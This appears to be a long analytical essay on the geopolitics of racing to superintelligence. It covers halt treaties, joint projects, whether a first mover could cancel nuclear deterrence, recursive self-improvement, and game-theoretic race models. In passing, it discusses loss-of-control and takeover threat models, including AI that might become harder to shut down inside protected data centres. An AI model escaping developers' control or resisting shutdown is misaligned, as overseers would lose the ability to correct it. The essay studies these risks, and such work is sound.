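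Opposition from business could be much stronger than in earlier cases. Scher compares AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that countries agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth roughly $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing the size of a market with a company's stock-market value exaggerates the difference, but AI is clearly a far larger industry. Unlike those chemicals, AI also becomes more useful as it becomes more dangerous.

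The case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose superintelligence could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then lead to about 6 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive now, which would justify about 13 years of delay. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case. If safety research made little progress during the halt, the delay would bring no such benefit to offset the additional deaths.

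Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that systems able to do so may already be dangerous. They agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially but want an agreement that could last longer if necessary. Governments could end a long halt early but might struggle to extend a short one as the deadline approached and companies prepared to restart.

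### Whether a halt would last

A halt may also break down. The race could then restart with more chips and better methods than before, leaving little time to use what safety researchers had learned. Supporters of Plan A can argue that gradual progress under supervision is safer than a long stop followed by a sudden rush.

Even a fairly effective ban on research might not stop every improvement. If secret or accidental progress continued at a third of its recent rate, the compute needed for a given ability would still fall about 39-fold in ten years. The technical body would test new models and could lower the limits as methods improved, but each reduction would affect more ordinary computers. A completely new approach to AI might not need specialised chips. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is less worried about this because people have long tried to build AI that works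 more like the brain and have not succeeded. Their failure is some evidence that such a breakthrough is difficult, though a long halt would give researchers more time to make one.

The draft also tries to discourage countries from leaving. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. It would still face Protective Actions if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

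Destroying AI chips and the factories that make them would make it harder for a country to restart AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against requiring this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think monitoring could work. Their draft would instead let the council limit chip production so that no country could build up a large surplus. A government that doubted the monitoring would have good reason to prefer destruction.

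### Who would control a joint project

A single project would remove competition, but also the competitors who might resist if its leaders abused their power. Supporters can answer that a project with several governments on its board would at least give more people a say than the current path. Scher and colleagues expect that if development continues as it is, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence.

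Technical controls might prevent one member of a joint project from taking over. Scher and colleagues describe two ways to discourage countries from withdrawing from a halt. The United States and China could have switches that permanently disable each other's chips, or chips could be designed to keep working only with several countries' approval. A joint project could use similar devices so that nobody could run its most powerful system alone, but they would offer no protection if the members agreed to use the system against everyone else. Countries outside the project, and citizens of the countries inside it, would need other ways to limit its power.

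The same concern applies to a halt, since officials would need new powers to watch researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse these powers but think superintelligence would threaten freedom more. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international checks. Those protections would be least reliable where courts and journalists are already weak, including in China, one of the two countries the agreement most needs.

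A joint project might also reach superintelligence sooner, because its members would pool their money, ideas and computers. If the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China, adding China's would increase the total by only about 6%. It could make a much bigger difference if the leading American companies combined their computers and stopped keeping secrets from each other. The members would also fear rivals less, so they could spend more of their resources on safety. They would be more likely to do so if they agreed on a speed limit when they founded the project, before any of them knew how close it was to success.

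## Would the first to reach superintelligence dominate the rest?

People who want to race to superintelligence, deter it by sabotage or ban it by treaty mostly assume that the first state to build it could dominate the rest. For that to happen, an intelligence explosion would have to turn a lead of months into a lead equivalent to many years. The leader would then have to use it to build weapons or defences that cancelled its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Bostrom's account of takeoff speeds dealt mainly with the first step, but researchers have since raised serious doubts about both steps.

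### How much a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War, in which a technological gap of 20 to 30 years separated the two sides. A six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress if AI sped up all technology tenfold, and one year if AI doubled the pace, both far short of that gap. For a six-month lead to equal 20 years, AI would have to make progress forty times faster. A two-year lead would require only a tenfold increase.

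These calculations assume that AI speeds up every stage of a weapons program equally, even testing the weapon, building the factories and training soldiers to use it. Suppose a new weapon normally takes five years: two for research and design, one for testing, and two for manufacturing and deployment.

| What AI speeds up (invented numbers) | Time to field the weapon | Overall speed-up | Value of a six-month lead |
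|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage, tenfold | 6 months | 10 times | 5 years |
| Research and design only, tenfold | 3.2 years | 1.6 times | 9 months |
| Research and design tenfold, other stages twofold | 1.7 years | 2.9 times | 18 months |
| Every stage, twofold | 2.5 years | 2 times | 1 year |

If only research and design get faster, the weapon still takes more than three years to arrive, and rivals can use that time to prepare. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up the factories too. The value of a lead therefore depends as much on how quickly AI can change manufacturing as on how quickly it can produce ideas.

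*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on how much superintelligence would change relations between great powers. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still require thousands of small decisions about production and training. The people making those decisions want different things and know things that others don't. AI could give them better advice, but it couldn't resolve their disagreements. An army of robots might need fewer such decisions, but only after it had been built.

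### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

80,000 Hours and Epoch AI estimate that the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones. These estimates compare the test scores of released models, so they provide little evidence about the models companies keep for their own research and none about how quickly either country could turn AI into weapons.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure measures how much responsibility AI has rather than how much faster the research goes, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

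A larger question is whether AI's help could make progress keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic calculation, it requires a loop of three effects to be strong enough:

return on research × AI's contribution to research × effect of better methods on AI > 1

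Suppose a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes training methods 1.2% more efficient, each 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability adds 1% to research effort. The initial 1% increase in research effort then leads to a further 0.6% increase, then 0.36%, and so on, until the total levels off at 2.5%. If each 1% gain in capability added 2% to research effort instead, each increase would be 1.2 times as large as the one before.

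From the data available, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, which makes the loop roughly 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. But it appears to be getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

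Both percentages are very uncertain. Estimates of the yearly improvement in the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold in the set Cunningham and colleagues collected. With all else equal, using the highest estimate instead of the lowest would raise the return on research by about 80%, a larger proportional difference than the one between 9% and 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on what share of research budgets companies spend on running AI as a researcher.

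Governments may find it hard to tell when the loop has become strong enough to start an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a similar threshold, which AI research could cross before anyone saw progress accelerate. Progress could also be rapid for other reasons, such as more spending, while research remained below the threshold. A government that judged a rival only by its AI systems' test scores could therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion or mistake other rapid progress for one.

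Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose half the computation used in training goes to a process that AI can't improve. Eliminating the other half would then only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce a burst of progress that soon stalls. Data could also run short, or research could depend on human judgement that AI still lacks.

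Experiments also need a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Even a huge number of automated researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The United States has far more compute than China, so this bottleneck would probably slow China more. The bottleneck would reduce the years of progress an American lead represents, but it would also make that lead harder for China to close.

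AI could also become extremely good at improving AI without becoming equally good at everything else. A computer can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but a navy has to test a new submarine detector at sea. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between "narrow" abilities, which improve AI, and "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. An acceleration in narrow abilities alone would look like an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory but might give its owner little military power. Better AI also earns money that pays for more chips and data. This feedback through the economy could remove some bottlenecks, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower.

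### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

The second step towards dominance is to make nuclear retaliation impossible. The leader could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely to work against a state that takes precautions.

A surprise attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same time. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. Even with a 99.9% chance for each weapon, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one survives. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real targets, so it would have to trust simulations for its estimate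 of these chances.

The chances would not be independent if one cyberattack could disable every weapon at once. To protect the systems that control nuclear weapons, Fearon proposes disconnecting them from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. He also points out that an attack on communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy its rival's weapons or overthrow the rival's government before the rival recovered.

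The defender could also deploy decoys, or choose between its generals' plans by coin toss, so that even a superintelligence couldn't predict the choice. If AI made submarines easy to find in the ocean, the United States could keep some in Lake Superior and Russia could keep some in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or launch so many missiles and decoys that the defence could not track them all. If no missile could get through, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, just as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

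Several of these countermeasures would make the world more dangerous. A government that hid bombs in foreign cities would risk losing one, and the other side might start a war if it found one. Fearon accepts that restoring a deterrent could mean a costly and risky arms race. Even if the leader probably couldn't escape retaliation, as he argues, trying to could still do harm.

Fearon also doubts that enormous wealth would make a country dominant. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States, despite its superiority, has not forced it to give them up. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state defending its independence would usually bid higher than a state trying to take it away.

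But the leader could still win a dispute if its rival cared less about the outcome. Fearon thinks AI might help a state seize or defend territory that is not vital to its opponent, and he worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons of their own. The first state to build superintelligence might therefore gain great influence over much of the world without being able to give orders to the United States, China or Russia. That influence would be very valuable, but it would not be a decisive strategic advantage.

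The main objection to Fearon is that he may be underestimating superintelligence because nobody can imagine what it could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems. He replies that we can't usefully discuss policy if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow. His reply is a good reason to prepare for specific threats, but it isn't evidence that unimagined ones are impossible.

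Timing may be a bigger weakness in his argument. Countermeasures work only if the defender has them ready before the leader's new weapons arrive. China, Russia and the United States already have submarines and mobile launchers, so they would not be starting from nothing. Testing and manufacturing new weapons would probably delay the attacker as well. But if AI sped up manufacturing as much as research, a state without similar AI might have only months to develop countermeasures. The nuclear deterrent is therefore more secure if the leader still depends on ordinary factories than if, as Aschenbrenner expects, robots build new weapons almost as quickly as AI can design them.

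### Whether rivals could copy the leader

A leader may also lose its advantage if other countries steal or copy its technology. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, wrote that the leading companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. He therefore expected other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they had to adapt and run the stolen systems.

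Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed, suggests that China might be happy to let the United States finish first. Its leaders might expect to steal the results and use them better, or might doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private company. Sabotage would then make little sense, because it would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. If American officials assume that China is desperate to win, they may prepare for an attack that China does not want to make.

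Stolen technology goes out of date quickly during an intelligence explosion. If progress is ten times faster than usual, a model stolen three months ago is behind by what would ordinarily be two and a half years of progress. The thief could use it to start its own explosion, but with a tenth of the leader's compute it could run only about a tenth as many copies. Theft can stop a rival from being left with nothing, but may not let it catch up. Theft is most likely to keep the two sides level if progress is fairly slow or the thief can keep stealing new models. As Bostrom warned, the thief might lose access to new models if AI replaced the researchers who could leak them.

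### Whether faster progress would calm relations

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, argues that faster progress might be safer, although most people who worry about a race want it to slow down. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what they plan to do with it. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake.

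Kreps thinks AGI could then help governments understand each other. It could simulate how a rival might respond to sanctions or a blockade, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Governments and companies would keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them and presenting their forecasts. Rivals that still disagreed about their aims might at least agree on which actions were likely to start a war.

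Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of training runs. She recognises that a state might gain by hiding its progress while its rival was open. If governments raced as fast as she recommends but in secret, they would remain as uncertain as before.

Kreps supports her case with the crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. But that uncertainty did not end when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, since the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years later. Governments might also need years of experience with AGI before they trusted its forecasts, especially if a rival had built it.

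Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies afraid of falling behind have less time for safety. He observed in 2025 that outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. More efficient testing may explain some of the change, but Brundage doubts it explains all of it, since companies were still releasing models with problems they could have found beforehand. His evidence is about companies, but a government in a hurry could be tempted to rush testing too.

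### Fear without a decisive advantage

Even if Fearon is right that superintelligence wouldn't overturn nuclear deterrence, governments may not believe him. Mueller argues that peace depends more on what leaders think AI can do than on what it can actually do. But he notes that fear alone does not start a war, because leaders would also have to decide that an attack was likely to help and worth the risk of retaliation.

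RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on exercises in which participants debated the risks to American security if China, rather than an American company, reached AGI first. Participants' views about the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered actions that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were more inclined to recommend acting against China's AI progress. Like other war games, the exercises are only modest evidence of what a president would do, but they do show that people given the same scenario can recommend very different policies because they disagree about how much being first matters.

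The participants wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI would provide a lasting advantage. Such a judgement would be useful but might be impossible at the time, because officials would have to know how fast the AI could improve itself, how soon factories could use its designs and what defences a rival had prepared in secret.

### Preparing to ride it out

Frelinger and Mueller designed their AGI Rideout strategy for a government that can't answer those questions, drawing on the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. If the United States had an AI industry that could survive attacks and armed forces that could counter a rival's new weapons, it would have less reason to panic when a rival moved ahead, and its rivals would have less to gain from attacking first. The United States would also keep more options open for after AGI arrived.

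The strategy is useful in several possible futures. If AI brings only gradual changes, stronger networks and spare data centres still protect the country against ordinary attacks. If AI accidents become common, resilience might even help a country more than being first. RAND has argued separately that a country's skill at managing AI risks could give it a strategic advantage, because accidents and disruption would hurt its less careful competitors more.

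*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned assessment on a blog, praises Rideout's aims but doubts that the strategy could cope with an intelligence explosion. A leader whose AI kept improving might develop new weapons faster than others could respond, so surviving the first shock would only postpone defeat. Rideout is therefore a good policy if the sceptics are mostly right about bottlenecks and nuclear deterrence, but it offers much less protection if they are wrong. Even then, spare data centres and better defences would give a country more time.

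The assessment also finds a possible contradiction in the plan for spotting threats. By its account, the strategy criticises MAIM for assuming that states could tell when a rival was close to AGI, but relies on a new intelligence centre to detect dangerous uses of AI early enough to respond. Detecting dangerous uses may be easier than detecting progress towards AGI, since a new missile needs tests and factories while a training run may look like ordinary business. But a cyberweapon needs neither tests nor factories, and it could be ready long before anyone outside the laboratory knew about it.

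Cost is another difficulty. According to the same assessment, Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively cheap, but duplicate data centres, tighter security and new government agencies could become expensive and slow American research. In his chapter for the 2025 collection, Mueller himself warned that most defensive measures have to be paid for in advance, and that protecting some targets achieves little if an attacker can choose an unprotected one. A government with a limited budget might protect the largest data centres first and leave the power stations that supply them vulnerable.

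Rideout would also do little to prevent loss of control. It doesn't restrict the pace of AI development, so companies would still have the same commercial reasons to hurry. Protecting data centres from foreign missiles would not make the AI inside them safer, and might make that AI harder to shut down if its developers lost control.

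## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A country that could survive a rival's success would have less reason to race, but it might race anyway if it expected its rival to. Stopping them both would take penalties if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma, proof that the rival is holding back can be enough.

Suppose two governments agree not to race, and inspectors can report violations but nobody will punish violators. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both governments would ignore the inspectors and race, but in a trust dilemma, a report that neither has cheated could keep both from racing. The assurances Mazarr wants the United States and China to give each other would therefore work much better in a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as one. Other researchers have tried to work out when the race is a trust dilemma.

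### Weighing the danger against the lead

The simplest model is in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two identical countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get a payoff of *A*. The other gets a smaller payoff, *B*, from using what its rival has built.

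If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war. A country with a cautious rival therefore gains this much by accelerating, before it counts the danger:

gain from speed = (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from speed is larger than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain from speed is 2.

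| Outcome for one country (invented numbers) | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

If the shared loss is 1, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. If the loss is 3, it does better to match its rival. It still accelerates if its rival does, because it will suffer the loss either way and accelerating improves its chance of being first. In this model, then, no shared loss is large enough to make a country hold back alone.

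The greater the danger, the less a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is higher than the gain from speed divided by the shared loss. That threshold is 67% when the shared loss is 3 and 10% when it is 20. The change from one game to the other is therefore less abrupt than their names suggest, because just past the boundary a country would still need to be almost certain that its rival will hold back.

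Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China need a common assessment of the risks and a way to check on each other. They list several assumptions that could change the result. The second country might benefit more than the first, for instance by avoiding its mistakes, and China may care more about using AI widely than about building it first. The danger might also be greater if both countries accelerated than if only one did, which would give a country some reason to hold back even if its rival were racing.

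*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model to answer the writer Hunter Ash. Ash had argued that countries could not deter each other from building AGI the way they deter nuclear attacks, because building AGI and using it are the same act, and the loser could not retaliate. He thought restraint would make sense only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%.

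In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. The race is a trust dilemma if the chance of losing control is greater than this:

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

As Ash said, the threshold is 50% if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad. The essay argues that the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly stated or implied risk estimates high enough to make an agreement feasible.

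The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, so the essay concludes, correctly, that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear still raises how confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back, as it did with the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9, and there is a 20% chance of losing control. If defeat is worth −1, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If defeat is worth −5, it needs to be at least 71% confident.

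It is also unclear whose values belong in the formula. A reader pointed out that superintelligence might let a leader avoid ageing and death, which would make winning far more valuable to the leader than to the country. The essay's author replied that few government leaders were considering this, though the heads of AI companies might be.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the more basic point that hurrying is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. People's racing shows that they think hurrying is good for them, but they may be wrong.

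### A race that takes years

These models give each country one decision, but a race to superintelligence would involve many. Cooperation can survive in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats in one round may lose its rival's cooperation in later rounds. But the race ends when somebody wins, and there may be no later round in which to punish the winner.

Abraham and colleagues allow for this by giving AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a shared cost of 1, suppose each country earns 1 per round if neither accelerates, 0.8 if both do, and 1.3 if it accelerates alone. Suppose also that each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. With these invented numbers, restraint is stable as long as AGI has less than about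 a 48% chance of arriving in the next round.

This suggests that countries could cooperate for years and then start racing just as the technology became most dangerous. The problem may be worse in practice, because the chance of superintelligence arriving would probably rise over time. A country that expected cooperation to collapse later would have less to lose by ending it now. The example also assumes that, in the meantime, countries do better when they all hold back than when they all race. If faster development brings in more money from customers, that would also encourage racing.

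*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a consortium to make cooperation more rewarding. Developers who joined would register their large training runs in advance and share model weights with other members. Each new member would make the shared knowledge more valuable. A member would lose access to it within 72 hours of a confirmed breach of the rules. In Young's model, cooperation is stable if the benefits of sharing are large enough, verification is affordable, and punishment is severe.

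The model includes random audits that detect a cheating developer 80% of the time. A cheating developer with a one in four chance of an audit in each period would have a 20% chance of getting caught each time and a 51% chance of getting through three periods undetected. But Young's sketch of a proof borrows a theorem that assumes everyone can always see what the others have done and that the game continues forever. The sketch gives reasons why cooperation might last, but it doesn't prove that it would last if audits are imperfect and the race ends. Sharing weights would also bring rivals closer together, so each would need less time to overtake the others if the consortium broke up.

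Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root's first model is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to others. Root thus agrees with the other RAND researchers that shared danger can give rivals a reason to cooperate.

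### When each state would pause

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before two unequal states stopped racing. Their preprint has five variables:

- Δ (delta) is the leader's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the states are level.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
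- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- σ (sigma) is the amount of uncertainty. The smaller it is, the more reliably the stronger state wins.
- *s* is the chance that a state's AI is safe if that state wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

Racing therefore carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It also gives a state a boost equal to a lead of 0.15 over a rival that pauses. If *s*′ is the rival's level of safety, a state's expected payoff is:

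chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is *P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The value of the boost is *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ σ. Roussel and colleagues compare the payoffs from pausing and racing and find four thresholds for *C*. A state pauses when *C* is above the threshold that applies to it. The last two columns give the results for *s* = 0.85, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2.

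| Decision | Threshold for *C* | States level | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 0.76 | Below 0 |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 2.16 | 0.70 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1 | 0.76 | 1.57 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1 | 2.16 | 3.63 |

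When the states are level, both race if a catastrophe would be less than 0.76 times as bad as a safe win would be good. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it falls under what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, where mutual racing is the only stable outcome. If a catastrophe would be more than 2.16 times as bad as a safe win would be good, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Trust lies between the two thresholds, and there each state races if it expects the other to race and pauses if it expects the other to pause.

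The trust a state needs varies widely within that middle range. If *C* is 1, a state should pause only if it is about 70% confident that its rival will. If *C* is 2, it needs only about 6% confidence, because pausing while the rival races is then almost as good as racing.

If σ falls to 0.1, the thresholds for level states rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. A small boost is then more likely to decide who wins, so racing is more tempting. Lowering *W* has the opposite effect. With σ at 0.2, if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.23 and 1.2. A promise to share the gains could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma without making anyone more afraid of AI.

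### A laggard that races while the leader pauses

In the fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader is far enough ahead to pause safely, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. When the gap is 0.2 and *C* is 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does.

If both pause, the leader has a 73% chance of winning and the laggard 27%. If only the laggard races, the leader's chance falls to 56% and the laggard's rises to 44%. The leader still prefers to pause because racing would increase its own chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 6.6% when only the laggard races, compared with 15% when both do.

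In this model, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing, which complicates the argument for staying ahead. A laggard that will probably lose anyway gives up little by gambling. The minimum cost of catastrophe at which it would join a pause rises from 0.76 when the states are level to 1.57 with a gap of 0.2, and to about 2.1 with a gap of 0.4.

Assurance cannot solve this problem, because the laggard already knows the leader is pausing and races for that reason. The leader could threaten a penalty or slow the laggard down, for example by denying it chips. It could also offer a share of the gains. In the example above, the laggard would pause if losing were worth at least 22% as much as winning. But the laggard would have to believe that the leader would still share after winning.

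### What the thresholds leave out

The 15% risk is an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues support with surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. An earlier survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. The model depends on how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, which none of these figures measures.

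Changing the figure has a surprising effect because a riskier project in the model is also faster. The thresholds below are for level states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2. In the last column, the boost from racing stays at 0.15 and only the risk changes.

| Risk from racing | Thresholds if more risk brings more speed | Thresholds if the boost stays at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.21 and 1.70 | 4.28 and 9.61 |
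| 15% | 0.76 and 2.16 | 0.76 and 2.16 |
| 30% | 0.29 and 3.06 | Below 0 and 0.30 |

If a government thought the risk was 5% and the boost was unchanged, it would race against a pausing rival unless it thought catastrophe was more than four times as bad as winning was good. If it thought the risk was 30%, it would pause even if it thought catastrophe was less than a third as bad as winning was good. Small disagreements about the risk can therefore matter more than which game is used to model the race.

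The treatment of a pause is a more serious problem. If both states pause, they keep competing, the delay carries no penalty, and one of them still wins safely. This describes slow, careful development better than the moratorium in the paper's title, under which nobody would build superintelligence. Treating a pause this way also explains why a state might pause alone. At parity, a state that pauses while its rival races still has a 32% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe.

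Suppose instead that a pause means stopping completely. If both states stop, nobody wins, and each values the result at 0.5. If only one stops, the other is certain to build superintelligence. Keeping *W* at 1 and the risk at 15%, mutual restraint is stable only when *C* is above 2.33. Each year of delay might also make the pause less attractive. If its value fell to 0.3, the threshold would rise to 3.67.

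If the alternative to racing is a complete halt, a state also never gains by stopping alone, however terrible a catastrophe would be. Its rival will impose the 15% risk anyway, and racing gives the state a chance of winning. This rules out Safe Harmony and Subversion, leaving only a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Supporters of a halt would therefore need to assure even governments that were very frightened of superintelligence that their rivals would stop too.

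Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a reply to the RAND model around this cancellation. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and each side decides when to deploy its AGI. If a rival's AGI would be just as dangerous, a side faces the same danger whether it deploys or waits, so only the prize influences its decision. Competitors may then deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than if nobody had built AGI. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that companies in a large enough market will race for AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

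Tan and the RAND researchers agree about what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but disagree about whether to assume that it will. A country that can influence its rival's choice can still avoid the catastrophe, so the danger no longer cancels out when it compares racing with holding back. The danger also doesn't cancel out if one developer is more careful than the other, or if a second project adds to the risk. The cancellation therefore explains well why a race is hard to leave, but it doesn't show that two countries could not stop together.

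Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence against this, though they were partial and brief. Tan proposes large penalties for unsafe deployment and a rule that the winner share the prize. Governments could impose both on companies, but no court could impose them on the United States or China.

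### When states disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same value of *C* and leave differing beliefs to later work, but real governments may disagree sharply about *C*. The table shows what the model implies for two level states that know each other's estimates, again with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2.

| | B's estimate below 0.76 | B's estimate from 0.76 to 2.16 | B's estimate above 2.16 |
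|---|---|---|---|
| **A's estimate below 0.76** | Both race | Both race | A races, B pauses |
| **A's estimate from 0.76 to 2.16** | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| **A's estimate above 2.16** | A pauses, B races | Both pause | Both pause |

A government that dismisses the danger can thus force a moderately worried rival to race. If the rival is very worried, it pauses while the dismissive government races, as a laggard would, even though neither is ahead. But if one government is very worried and the other moderately worried, both can pause, provided the moderately worried one knows that its rival will not race.

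Governments would not usually know each other's estimates. Suppose both put *C* at 1, so each needs to be about 70% confident that the other will pause. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other dismisses the danger, neither can be more than 60% confident that the other will pause. Both race, although both would have paused if they had known what the other believed. Joint research on the risks could help by bringing the two estimates closer together and showing each government what the other thinks.

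Simply telling a rival about one's fears would be less convincing. In every version of the model, a state that races benefits if its rival pauses. A government that intended to race would therefore have a reason to say it was worried, so its rival would learn little from hearing this unless the government also gave something up.

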